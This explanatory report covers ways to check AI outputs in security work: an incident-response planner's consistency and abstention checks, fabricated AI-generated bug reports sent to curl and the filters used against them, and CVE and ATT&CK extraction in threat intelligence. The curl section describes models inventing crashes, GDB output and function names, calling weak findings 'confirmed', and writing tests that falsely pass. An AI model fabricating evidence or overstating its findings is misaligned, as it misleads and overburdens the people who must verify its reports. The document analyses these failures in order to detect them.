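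The researchers also wrote the reference plans, because the original datasets label the attacks but do not include responses. A model trained on the team's idea of a good response has an advantage when the same team decides which steps were necessary. That decision directly affected the scores in 2025, when any action with an unnecessary step counted as two actions. A comparison with plans by independent experts would be more convincing.

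Recovery time here is measured in actions, not minutes. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, point out that isolating a machine may take seconds while forensic analysis can take hours. The count also leaves out feedback. If each request for feedback counted as one action, the planner's total would be 14.26, still lower than Gemini's. But testing an action or waiting for an expert may take longer than the action itself.

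The delay matters most at the start of a ransomware attack, when the malware may encrypt more machines within a few minutes. An operator could isolate infected machines under a fixed rule and use the planner only for the later steps.

### When the model is consistently wrong

If all three proposals rest on the same mistake, their agreement can keep the planner from abstaining. Suppose a misleading alert leads the model to blame a flaw that the server does not have. It proposes three ways of patching the flaw and predicts five more actions after each. The consistency is 1, so the planner accepts one of the proposals.

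The calibration partly accounts for consistent mistakes. Only four of the 100 bad cases can score higher than the 96th, so if the threshold of 0.9 meets the 5% limit, consistent mistakes must have been rare in the example incidents. They may be much more common when the network runs unfamiliar software or the attacker has planted false entries in the logs. The new cases then don't resemble the calibration cases, so the guarantee does not apply.

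Li measured how such a change can affect a conformal method. In his tests, six open models classified network traffic and then identified the type of attack. For each decision, the system returned a set of possible labels that should include the right one at least 90% of the time. The sets met this target on average when the test data resembled the calibration data. But when Li applied models calibrated on one dataset to traffic from another, the sets never included the right label, even in a case where the model's best guess was right 78% of the time.

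At least 96% of those sets were empty, which would have warned an operator that something was wrong. Hammar's planner might give no such warning if its proposals repeat the same mistake, because they would agree just as good proposals do.

The model's proposals may share mistakes, judging by a test in the 2025 paper. The planner in that paper also generated several actions and chose the one with the shortest predicted recovery. If each proposal were hallucinated independently with probability h, all N would be hallucinated with probability h^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. In the test, the hallucination rate fell much more slowly, roughly linearly. Hammar and colleagues attribute this to using only three simulated recoveries per prediction, but shared mistakes among the proposals would have a similar effect.

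They also proved that the 2025 planner would always avoid a hallucinated action if at least one proposal was sound and the model's predictions were accurate enough. The accuracy condition is hard to meet. If a recovery takes up to 12 actions and every useful action shortens it by at least one action, the model's probabilities for what happens next can be off by only about 0.3 percentage points in total. Because hallucinations declined slowly, the researchers concluded that their model did not fully meet this condition.

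The model also decides when the incident is over, and the consistency check does not cover that decision. If the model wrongly concludes that the attacker has lost access, the plan ends too early.

Two changes might help, though the researchers tested neither. One is to have a model from another developer make the predictions. The guarantee would still hold after recalibration, and the second model might not share the first one's mistake. The other is to send a random sample of the accepted actions for feedback too. The planner currently collects evidence only when the model's proposals disagree, so it cannot detect when a confident proposal is wrong.

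### Testing commands in a digital twin

Hammar's later work with Gao and Li relies more on outside evidence. A conventional planning algorithm uses a simplified simulation of the network to decide which server to repair first, taking into account how the attack could spread. A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model then writes the commands for that server, and the system tests them in a digital twin before using them on the real network. These tests can catch a mistaken command even if the model would have proposed it every time.

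Gao and colleagues tested the system on a network of five servers under three attack scenarios. They measured how long the recovery actions took to run as well as how many there were. The average time was 15.1% shorter than for leading general models, and the system recovered the network more than 90% of the time. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026), which describes a related planner, reports recovery 23% faster than its baselines but lists more realistic time costs as future work.

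A twin is useful only to the extent that it resembles the affected network. If the attacker has created a hidden account that the twin lacks, a test there cannot show whether the plan removes it. Five servers are also far fewer than most companies have, and someone has to build the twin before an attack and keep it up to date. A team without a twin would have to get feedback from an expert. This may be manageable at 2.24 requests per incident, but about half of the requests would concern actions that were already sound.

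## Vulnerability reports: fabricated findings and the checks made before reporting

A digital twin lets a team test a command before relying on it. When a model claims to have found a flaw in a program, someone can often do a similar test by running the program on the input that supposedly breaks it. The open-source project curl has received reports both with and without this check. From 2023 to early 2026, many described flaws that did not exist. Since then, most have described something real, and the harder task is judging whether it endangers anyone.

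Curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it runs in up to 30 billion places, according to Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026). In 2019 the project began a bug bounty, which paid between $500 and $10,000 for reports of real vulnerabilities, depending on their severity. The reports came through HackerOne, a website that passes them to software projects.

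### An invented crash

On 4 May 2025 a HackerOne user called evilginx reported a serious flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol for fetching web pages. An HTTP/3 connection carries several streams of data at once. The report, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), describes a malicious server that makes two streams depend on each other, which supposedly corrupts curl's memory and might let the attacker run code.

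The report looked thorough, with a test server, a launch script and output from GDB, a tool for inspecting a running program. The output showed a crash in a function called "ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame". It also showed a processor register full of the letter A, which suggests that outside data has overwritten memory.

All of this was false. According to Stenberg's slides for *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), curl has no such function, the crash does not happen, and the GDB session and register contents were made up. The curl project closed the report as "not applicable". Brockmeier recounts that Stenberg told his audience he had wasted far too much time on it because he was still inexperienced with such reports.

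The report contained clues that the finding was fabricated. The GDB output appeared under the heading "Expected Output", so it was a prediction rather than a record of an actual run. The change to the test server had the file identifiers 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, which look like placeholders. The quickest check would have been to search curl's source code for the function name. This is like looking up a package in a registry, because the source code contains every function that curl defines.

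A search cannot expose a false claim about code that exists. In December 2023 a user reported a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) in curl's code for WebSocket, an internet protocol. The report was in good English and proposed a fix, and the user had a decent reputation on HackerOne. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg says he read the code three times in the first 19 minutes and found no overflow. He then asked the reporter where it was, received several more hallucinated answers and closed the report that afternoon.

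### The share of reports that were real

By January 2024 curl had received 415 reports through the bounty. It confirmed 64 as vulnerabilities and classed 77 as "informative", which usually means an ordinary bug. In 2025, six years into the programme, Stenberg gave totals of 520 reports, 78 vulnerabilities and 104 informative reports. He had marked only 11 of the 520 as "AI slop", his name for junk that someone generates with a model and submits unchecked. Subtracting the first totals from the second gives the second row of this table:

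| Period | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Informative, usually ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2024 | 15% (64 of 415) | 19% |
| January 2024 to spring 2025 | 13% (14 of 105) | 26% |
| First half of 2025 | about 5% | not given |
| Stenberg's estimate in February 2026 | 3% to 5% | not given |
| Spring 2026 | 15% to 16% | higher than before |

The 5% comes from Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), which also puts slop at about 20% of the year's submissions. With about two submissions a week, 5% means only two or three real vulnerabilities in half a year, so one or two more would have changed the percentage considerably. The percentage kept falling, however, and in February 2026 Stenberg estimated that one report in 20 or 30 was real. In his slides, he put slop at 30% to 70% of submissions and warned that the exact rate is hard to assess.

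A fabricated report takes minutes to generate and much longer to reject. In 2025, three or four of the seven people on curl's security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, a total of 1.5 to 12 person-hours. Some members of the team had only about three hours a week for curl.

Stenberg first tried to deter people who sent slop. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts. He also tried public shaming, which helped a little. On 1 February 2026 the project shut down the bounty.

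### After the bounty

The reports then improved quickly. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that slop had stopped being a problem by April and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at or above its 2024 level. Almost every report now involved AI.

Ending the bounty may have helped, but it probably wasn't the main reason. A few days after the shutdown, Stenberg said early data suggested it might not make much difference. At his February talk, an audience member described a 600% rise in reports to a project that had never paid a bounty. More than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend as curl. When asked what curl had changed, Stenberg (2026) said it had changed nothing and only the tools were different. But curl had just stopped paying for reports, so the effect of ending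 the bounty cannot be separated from the effect of the new tools using curl's figures alone.

The share of genuine reports recovered, but the workload grew much heavier. In early 2025 curl received two reports a week, 5% of them genuine, or roughly one real vulnerability every ten weeks. By May 2026 it was receiving more than one report a day, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*. At that pace, a 15% share yields about one real vulnerability a week, about ten times the earlier rate, along with about six reports that are not vulnerabilities, about three times the earlier rate.

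Many of those other reports were useful. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received in 2026 before November described ordinary bugs. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as it confirmed through the bounty between 2019 and July 2025, although the 2026 figure includes vulnerabilities from every source.

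### What set the useful reports apart

Good AI-assisted reports began to arrive while the slop was still getting worse. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025* describes a week in which two people sent the curl project test code that did not use curl. In the same week, he received several very accurate and detailed reports, mostly from the researcher Joshua Rogers. A longer list from Rogers, made with AI tools, led to about 50 bug fixes, according to *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025). The list also contained some false positives and many minor issues that the team did not think worth fixing.

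Stenberg had learned to recognise AI-written reports by their politeness, perfect English, bullet points and length, which he still finds excessive. These signs were a useful warning when most such reports were junk. By autumn 2026, every vulnerability report to curl involved AI to some extent, so these signs no longer helped to distinguish true reports from false ones.

The main difference was better evidence. Stenberg values AI tools for noticing when code does not do what the comment beside it says, departs from a protocol's specification, or makes a wrong assumption about another library. In each case a maintainer can compare two existing texts. Recent reports also often include a reproducer, a small program or set of instructions that triggers the fault. Writing one used to be difficult, but now it takes a prompt or two.

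The results also depended on who used the tool. Many people who sent slop passed on whatever the model wrote, and answered Stenberg's questions by pasting them into the model and sending back its replies. Rogers's list came from a researcher who knew what he was looking for. Stenberg had predicted in January 2024 that even a small human check would make such tools far more useful.

### Three filters and what they cost

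A system that searches code for flaws can check its findings before reporting them. One model reads the code and flags possible vulnerabilities. A second model reviews each one and rejects the unconvincing ones. The system then tries to reproduce the remaining faults by running the program, and a person decides which to report.

The reviewing model needs the code and the documentation as well as the claim. It can then look for the named function and check whether an attacker's input can reach it or whether an earlier line already blocks that input. If it reads only the first model's description, it can judge little more than whether it is plausible, as the HTTP/3 report was. A separate model may also share the first one's errors, and any review can discard real flaws. Stenberg's slides list AI analysers that dismiss valid reports among the problems AI has brought.

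Suppose the first model produces 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are real. The reviewing model keeps 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. The reproduction test then passes 80% of the real ones it receives and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Real flaws left | False candidates left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model's candidates | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After review by a second model | 45 | 95 | 32% |
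| After reproduction | 36 | 1 | 97% |

The reviewer removes nine tenths of the false candidates, but two thirds of what it passes is still false because there were so many false candidates to begin with. Reproduction removes almost all of the remaining false ones. The two filters also discard 14 real flaws, 5 at review and 9 at reproduction.

Without the review, the test alone would pass 40 real flaws and about 10 false ones, so 81% of the results would be real. With the review, the person receives four fewer real flaws and about nine fewer false ones. The review also reduces the number of tests from 1,000 to 140, which matters if each test requires building the program in a special configuration.

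The system could show a person the 103 candidates that passed the review but not the test, nine of which are real. At 1.5 person-hours each, the low end of Stenberg's range, checking them would take about 155 hours, or 17 hours per real flaw. Checking the 37 candidates that passed both filters would take about 55 hours, or an hour and a half per flaw. A team guarding a critical system may still decide the nine are worth the time, but a project run by volunteers probably can't spare that many hours.

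Any checker's results depend on the material it checks. If only 5 of the 1,000 candidates are real, as may happen with code that experts have already searched thoroughly, the share of candidates passing both filters that are real flaws drops from 97% to 78%.

### Four searches of curl

Curl's maintainers have judged the results of several AI-assisted searches, so their figures are more credible than a vendor's own. However, the figures cover only one program, which is unusually well tested.

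The first large batch came from two security companies, ZeroPath and Aisle, and the maintainers did most of the filtering themselves. By October 2025 they had worked through 809 possible issues and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, or about 120, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. The other 85% may include real issues, since the maintainers leave trivial ones alone.

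Later searches sent them shorter lists. The table shows how the maintainers classified the findings:

| Search | Check before curl received the findings | Findings | Vulnerabilities | Other bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos, May 2026 | The model re-read the source code | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June 2026 | A security engineer worked on it for a week | 22 | 1 | not given | not given |
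| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | Each finding came with a reproducer | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected companies because it was so good at finding security flaws. Someone with access used it to search curl's code and sent the project a report, which Stenberg discusses in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session then checked each candidate flaw against the source code before recording it. The model was thus checking its own findings, and the proof consisted of its own reading of the code.

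The report called five findings "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team agreed with one, which it rated low in severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings already described in curl's documentation. The report also listed about twenty other bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false. So the model was good at finding bugs but much worse at identifying which were security problems. The 80% error rate is a very rough estimate because it is based on only five claimed vulnerabilities.

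OSS-Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for flaws, produced a similar result with more cases. On 5 November 2026 it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers and, in many cases, proposed fixes. The maintainers agreed that 41 were real problems, but only 5 were vulnerabilities. The false-positive share was therefore 9% if every real problem counts as a correct finding, or 89% if only vulnerabilities do.

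Part of the gap exists because curl had recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability, and Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low. More of them would have passed under the earlier rules. The figures also can't be used to measure how much the reproducers helped, because Anthropic does not appear to say which model OSS-Scanner uses, and the two searches took place six months apart.

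The worked example shows the same effect if the 950 false candidates include 200 ordinary bugs. If neither filter can tell a bug from a vulnerability, both pass at the same rates, and 144 bugs get through along with the 36 vulnerabilities and one false claim. Of the 181 results, 99% describe something real, but only 20% are vulnerabilities.

The June list came from an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI and presumably using its models. The curl project was treating one of the 22 issues as a confirmed vulnerability when *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) came out. The engineer had listed issues of varying severity and had not claimed that all 22 were vulnerabilities, so the other 21 were not necessarily false alarms.

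Stenberg counted only the reports that reached curl, so his figures don't show what share of findings were false before the checks, or how many real flaws the checks discarded. Later discoveries give some idea of what the Mythos search missed. Its report covered all of curl's protocols and much else, and contained one real vulnerability. Five weeks later curl had 18 vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. The release after that fixed 9 more, and the October release was due to fix another 22, including one of high severity, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). The team may already have known about some of these in May, and new code may have introduced others, but this is unlikely to account for all of them. A short list from a careful system is therefore poor evidence that the code is safe.

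### What a reproduction cannot prove

A reproduction test is most convincing when the program crashes, but many vulnerabilities do not cause a crash. For example, a program that sends a password to the wrong server may keep running normally. Stenberg judged that a memory-safe programming language, which prevents most mistakes in handling memory, would probably have avoided 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed in 2026. A test that looks only for memory errors would therefore miss most of the other 67. The one confirmed vulnerability from the Mythos search was not a memory-safety vulnerability either.

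A test for a flaw that causes no crash must state what the program should have done, and the model may get this wrong. One of the 45 OSS-Scanner findings treated curl's correct behaviour as the fault, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it described. A test based on the same misunderstanding would pass. To catch this, someone has to compare the expected behaviour with the protocol's specification or curl's documentation, not with the model's account of them.

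The opposite mistake is to reject a real flaw because the test did not trigger it. Stenberg notes that AI tools can examine code for platforms and configurations on which the project cannot run its usual analysers. A testing system may be unable to run such code. Its failure to reproduce the flaw is then due to the test environment and is not evidence against the flaw, so the candidate should go to a person or wait until someone can run the code.

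A test can also trigger a real effect in a setting that nobody uses. Stenberg describes a clear trend of reports in which a model combines curl's options in ways that are unlikely in practice. In other reports, the strange result appears every time, so any developer who wrote such a program would notice it at once. This problem is older than AI. People have reported that curl can read a file on the user's own computer when the address begins with "file://". The demonstration works every time, but reading local files is the purpose of such addresses, so there is no flaw.

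Sometimes a test's result reflects only how its author wrote the test. The clearest examples are the two reproducers from September 2025 that did not use curl and so could not have shown a flaw in it. A less obvious example might be a test that copies one of curl's functions into a separate program but leaves out the checks curl makes before calling it. The copied function would then crash, although curl itself never would.

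This weakness can undo most of the benefit of reproduction. In the worked example, 1% of the false candidates passed the test. If the model writes its own tests and 20% of the false candidates pass, 19 false claims reach the person instead of 1, and the share of claims that are real flaws drops from 97% to 65%. The false claims would also be harder to dismiss, because each would come with a test that appears to prove it.

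Several precautions make a test harder to fool:

- Someone other than the test's author, or separate software, runs it against an unmodified official release.
- A record of the run shows that the program reached the code in question.
- A harmless input does not set off the same alarm.
- After the proposed fix, the original input no longer triggers the fault.

The last precaution needs care, because a change that disables the feature would also make the fault disappear. These steps show that the fault is in the program and not in the test, but they don't show that it matters to anyone.

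### The human decision

Curl's maintainers decide whether each report describes a vulnerability and, if so, rate it low, medium, high or critical, often by comparing it with recent cases. Stenberg finds AI models poor at telling bugs from vulnerabilities, though he says human reporters are bad at it too.

People also make mistakes, especially when tired. Stenberg warns in his slides that the volume of slop could lead the team to reject real reports. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026 to recover, hoping that nothing urgent would turn up.

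Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report suspected flaws of low or medium severity on its public GitHub page. Only those of high or critical severity stay private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so most of the work now happens in public. Anyone can dispute a severity rating or test a proposed fix. Attackers can also read the discussion, which gives them slightly longer to use a flaw before the fix is released. Stenberg accepts this for less serious flaws because the team can no longer manage the reports by itself.

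The curl maintainers can't just ignore trivial vulnerabilities. If they decline to give a genuine flaw a CVE identifier, the reporter can appeal, and another body may assign one. Stenberg therefore intends to reject more reports for describing problems that harm no users or existing applications. Systems that search for vulnerabilities could be required to apply the same test before sending a report, by naming a real application, or at least a plausible use of curl, in which the fault would cause harm. This would not have stopped the fabricated reports of 2025, since a model can also invent an application, but a maintainer can check whether an application exists much faster than whether a reported crash is real.

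Even accurate reports take work. When Stenberg wrote about the OSS-Scanner results, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed, and nobody had looked at another 23 that the service had classed as ordinary bugs. He said that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

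## Threat intelligence answers tied to documents and fixed identifiers

Threat intelligence analysts read reports of attacks to learn who carried them out, which methods the attackers used and which software flaws they exploited. Curl's maintainers can often check a claimed flaw by running the program, but these analysts rarely have such a test, because the attack usually happened on someone else's network and they have only a written report.

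A language model can read the reports and return its answers as identifiers. Software flaws have CVE numbers. Attack techniques have identifiers from ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the non-profit MITRE. For example, T1003.001 means stealing passwords from the memory of a Windows process called LSASS. Names for attackers are less consistent because security companies choose their own. The same Russian group appears as APT29, Cozy Bear and Nobelium.

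### Three kinds of bad identifier

If a report says that attackers took passwords from LSASS memory, the correct ATT&CK identifier is T1003.001. A model that returns T1003.099 has invented an identifier, because ATT&CK has no such entry. T1003.002 would also be wrong, because it is a real identifier but refers to a different store of Windows passwords.

Suppose the report says only that the attackers stole passwords, but the model returns T1003.001 (stealing credentials from LSASS memory) because it learned in training that this group usually uses that technique. The answer may be true, but the report does not support it. This matters if the group has changed its methods, or if the analyst counts the answer as new evidence that the group still uses the technique.

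A wrong identifier can also come from the report itself. Many reports mention flaws and techniques from earlier attacks as background, and a model may list them as part of the attack the report describes.

### Tests on full-length reports

*Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes an early benchmark, CTIBench (2024), whose tasks include finding ATT&CK techniques in a text, naming the attacker and estimating a flaw's severity. A successor, AthenaBench, draws questions from live databases so that it can include newly disclosed flaws. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) instead follows analysts' daily work, from sorting articles to drafting a report. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) concludes from *CyberThreat-Eval* that good benchmark scores do not show that a model is ready for such work.

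One reason for doubt is that earlier studies used short test texts. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, point out that these studies reported precision (the share of returned answers that are correct) of 83% to 89% on passages of about 20 to 100 words. Their own tests used 350 real reports on 86 attacker groups, averaging 3,009 words. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all 2024 models that have since been replaced.

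The table shows Gemini's results. Recall is the share of correct answers that the model found, and F1 combines precision and recall into one score. A campaign counts as correct only if both the attacker and the starting date are right.

| What the model had to find | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with examples in the prompt | F1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
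| Attacker | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| CVE identifiers | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Method of entry | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

When Gemini had a report to read, about three in ten of the CVE identifiers it returned were wrong, and it missed one in ten of the right ones. The other two models performed similarly. All three did far worse without a report. When asked which flaws a named group had exploited, they answered correctly only 10% to 21% of the time.

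Mezzi and colleagues got mixed results from examples and fine-tuning, though they conclude that neither helps. Examples improved the CVE scores of all three models, and fine-tuning made Gemini much better at identifying the method of entry. The fine-tuned scores for GPT-4o and Mistral are hard to interpret because they are identical for every kind of information, which suggests an error in the table.

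Mezzi and colleagues also ran the same prompts ten times, with settings meant to make the output as repeatable as possible. The range they calculated for the average score was at most 0.02 wide when the models read reports and 0.06 when they answered from memory. They consider this variation a serious risk, but it is small compared with the error rates. Repeating a question would therefore have exposed few of the mistakes, although stable averages can hide some changes in individual answers.

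GPT-4o's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Without examples, the average gap between the probability it gave its answers and the share that were correct ranged from 13 percentage points for methods of entry to 28 for CVE identifiers. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap to 18 points for CVE identifiers but widened it from 25 to 48 for campaigns. If the model is overconfident, as the researchers say, a rule that accepts any answer above 90% confidence would let through more errors than expected.

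### Newer models mostly copy the wrong names

In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) tested three current models on the same collection of reports: the inexpensive DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and OpenAI's larger GPT-6.1 Sol. The models found most of the right answers but also returned many wrong ones. GPT-6.1 Sol found 90% of the correct CVE identifiers, but only 6% of the identifiers it returned were correct. GLM-5.3-Flash returned about 15 identifiers per report, although the answer key never had more than two.

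Qian's precision figures are not comparable with those of Mezzi and colleagues, who scored their models differently. Qian's answer key contains only the main flaws in each attack, and the scoring counts every extra flaw a model lists as an error. The figures therefore don't show that models have become worse since 2024.

To find out what the extra answers were, Qian had two other language models label a sample of 360. Qian then weighted the results to represent the full set:

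| What the model returned | Share |
|---|---|
| Mentioned in the report only as background | 65.6% |
| Relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key | 19.9% |
| Matched the answer key | 12.7% |
| No support in the report | 1.2% |
| Other or unresolved | 0.6% |

Qian reports that 1.2% of false positives were hallucinated, but the table also includes answers that matched the key. Without those, about 1.4% of false positives were hallucinated and 75% were background mentions. The 1.2% is also a minimum, because the software was lenient in deciding whether the report mentioned a name. Human experts have not yet checked the labels, but hallucination seems to be a minor problem when a current model is given the report. The main problem seems to be distinguishing what the attackers used from what the report only mentions.

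Qian had DeepSeek and GLM check whether the names they had returned were related to the attack. DeepSeek accepted 93.3% of the correct names and 92.5% of the wrong names that the report mentioned, so its check was almost useless. GLM accepted 87.1% of the correct names and 50.1% of the wrong ones, so its check caught about half of the wrong names but also rejected about 13% of the correct ones.

Repeating the task five times helped to rank the answers by how consistently they came up. An analyst who reviewed the top 20% of CVE identifiers would find 96% of the correct ones the model had returned, though most of the identifiers in that group would still be wrong. The ranking failed at the top of the list of attackers' names, where 11 of the first 13 were wrong.

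### Three restrictions

A team can limit the model to retrieved documents, to a closed list of answers, or to identifiers that pass a lookup in the official database. They remove different errors:

| Restriction | Invented identifier | Real but wrong identifier | True but unsupported identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from retrieved documents | Rarer | Rarer or more common, depending on what the search finds | Removed if the model obeys |
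| Choose from a closed list | Removed if software enforces the list | Remains | Remains |
| Look up each identifier before display | Removed | Remains unless someone compares the official description with the report | Remains |

### Answering only from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a model consult catalogues and reports that it could not memorise. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with and without RAG. In plain RAG, the software picks the entries closest in meaning to the question. The researchers also designed a different search for each type of task. For a passage from a report, the model splits the text into separate actions, rewrites each in the catalogue's vocabulary, and searches for each one.

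The table gives F1 scores for three tasks. A weakness type is a general kind of flaw, such as a buffer overflow, and MITRE also catalogues these.

| Task | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Tailored retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a CVE to its weakness type, average of ten models | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Name the weakness types in a report passage, average | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Name the ATT&CK techniques in a report passage, average | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
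| The same ATT&CK task, GPT-5 alone | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| The same ATT&CK task, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Retrieval made the most difference when the question and the catalogue used similar language. Reports describe attacks in ordinary words, while ATT&CK uses technical names, so the search often returned the wrong entries. On average the right entry ranked between sixth and seventh, and a typical system passes only the first five results to the model. Plain retrieval lowered the ATT&CK scores of five of the ten models, because a model may copy a wrong entry from the results into its answer.

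The tailored search was better on average, but five of the ten models did worse with it than with plain retrieval when naming weakness types. All ten date from 2025 or earlier, so a team using a newer model would need to run its own comparison.

Instructing a model to use only the documents can also prevent correct answers. When the search returned the wrong evidence, GPT-5 still scored 42%, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to knowledge from its training. LLaMA 3 8B scored 18%. If GPT-5 had strictly followed such an instruction, it would have lost those correct answers, but it would also have had a reason to abstain. An analyst who needs a source for every claim may accept fewer correct answers.

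Retrieval also does not solve the problem of background mentions, because they are already in the document. In Qian's tests, retrieval and step-by-step reasoning raised the scores for naming attackers by up to 0.13 but changed the scores for CVE identifiers by no more than about 0.01.

### Choosing from a closed list

ATT&CK has few enough techniques to list in a prompt. There are too many CVE identifiers for that, but software can restrict the model to a list as it writes, as PackMonitor does with package names. Mezzi and colleagues listed the allowed methods of entry in the prompt. When the prompt had no examples, between a third and a half of the methods the models returned were still wrong.

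A closed list can also cause errors if it has no entry for "not stated" or "none of these". Investigators often can't tell how an attacker got in. If the model still has to choose between a malicious attachment, a malicious link and a stolen password, any choice is false. Similarly, if the attacker is a new group and the list contains only known ones, the model has to name one of those, and the answer looks like a normal attribution.

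Suppose 200 of 1,000 reports don't state the method of entry, and the model correctly identifies it in the other 800. Without a "not stated" option, the model gives 200 false answers, an error rate of 20%. Suppose that with the option, it answers "not stated" for 140 of the 200 but also for 40 of the 800. It then names a method for 820 reports and is wrong on 60 of them, or 7.3%, but it loses 40 answers that would have been correct.

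A required field in a form can force a false answer in the same way. If the field accepts only text in the form of a CVE identifier, the model must supply one even when the attackers used no software flaw. The designer should therefore allow an empty list as well as several entries, and provide separate options for "not stated", when the report lacks the information, and "none of these", when the catalogue has no suitable entry.

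The test data should include such reports too. If every example has an answer, a model that never chooses "not stated" will get a perfect score for that decision.

### Looking up each identifier

Software can also look up each identifier after the model writes it, as it can with package names. *Hallucinations at the Firewall* (Woo, 2026) proposes rule-based checks of this kind for fabricated CVE identifiers but has no results yet.

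How much a lookup helps depends on where the model got its answer. In Qian's tests, GLM returned roughly 1,300 wrong CVE identifiers for the 93 test reports, and 99.8% of them appeared somewhere in the report. If the reports' own identifiers were genuine, a lookup would have removed about three of the wrong ones. Lookups should be more useful when a model answers from memory, since it then has no text to copy from.

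Looking up an identifier is more useful if the lookup also retrieves the official description. An analyst will notice at once if a report describes an attack on a mail server but the identifier belongs to a printer flaw. A second model could make the same comparison, as it could with package descriptions. The comparison is harder for a newly disclosed flaw, because the database may reserve an identifier before publishing any details.

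To catch unsupported identifiers, the software has to check the report as well as the database. For a CVE, it can search the report for the number. This doesn't work for ATT&CK, because a report may describe a malicious link in an email without using the catalogue's name for it, "Spearphishing Link". The software could also ask the model to quote its evidence, but the models in Qian's study did this poorly. Even GPT-6.1 Sol's evidence passed a strict text comparison only 40% of the time. Some of those failures came from similar differences in wording, so requiring an exact match would also reject many correct answers.

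### Do strict formats make models less accurate?

Closed lists and lookups are easiest to apply when the model answers in a fixed format, usually JSON, which gives each value a named field. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether requiring such a format makes the answers worse.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that restricting a model's output format often weakened its reasoning. When GPT-3.5 solved school maths problems in JSON, it got 75% right if it could choose the fields but 49% if the prompt specified them. In a word puzzle, JSON mode led it to write the answer before the reasoning every time, so the reasoning could not help. Claude 3 Haiku's maths score fell from 87% to 23% in JSON, but 60% of its JSON answers had formatting errors, which may explain part of the drop.

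The same study found that strict formats could help when the task was to choose from a list. Gemini 1.5 Flash became much better at picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases when it had to use a strict format. Tam and colleagues suggest that the restriction prevented answers outside the list. Choosing an ATT&CK technique is more like this task than like solving a maths problem.

Later tests give conflicting results on what causes the loss. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, compared asking for a format with enforcing it through constrained decoding. Across six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, while the enforcement accounted for 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking for JSON caused little loss, but enforcing it caused losses of 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama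 3.1 8B.

Different test questions may explain some of this. Both studies tested Qwen3 8B. Lee and colleagues used competition maths, and the model lost 9.1 points when the prompt asked for JSON and 15.6 when software also enforced the format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* used easier school problems. Requiring a format probably does more harm when the model needs a long chain of reasoning.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that enforcing an output format in software should do no harm if the prompt specifies the same format, because the software then blocks only invalid answers. When the two matched, constrained decoding did better than unconstrained decoding in all of the paper's comparisons. However, reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than reasoning in ordinary text.

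Much of the damage may come from formats that leave no room to reason, which would help reconcile the results. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) gave hard maths problems to GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. It got about 60% right when it could reason freely, but 10% when it had to put its answer directly into a function call, the format models use to operate other software. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer in plain text and then convert it to the required format.

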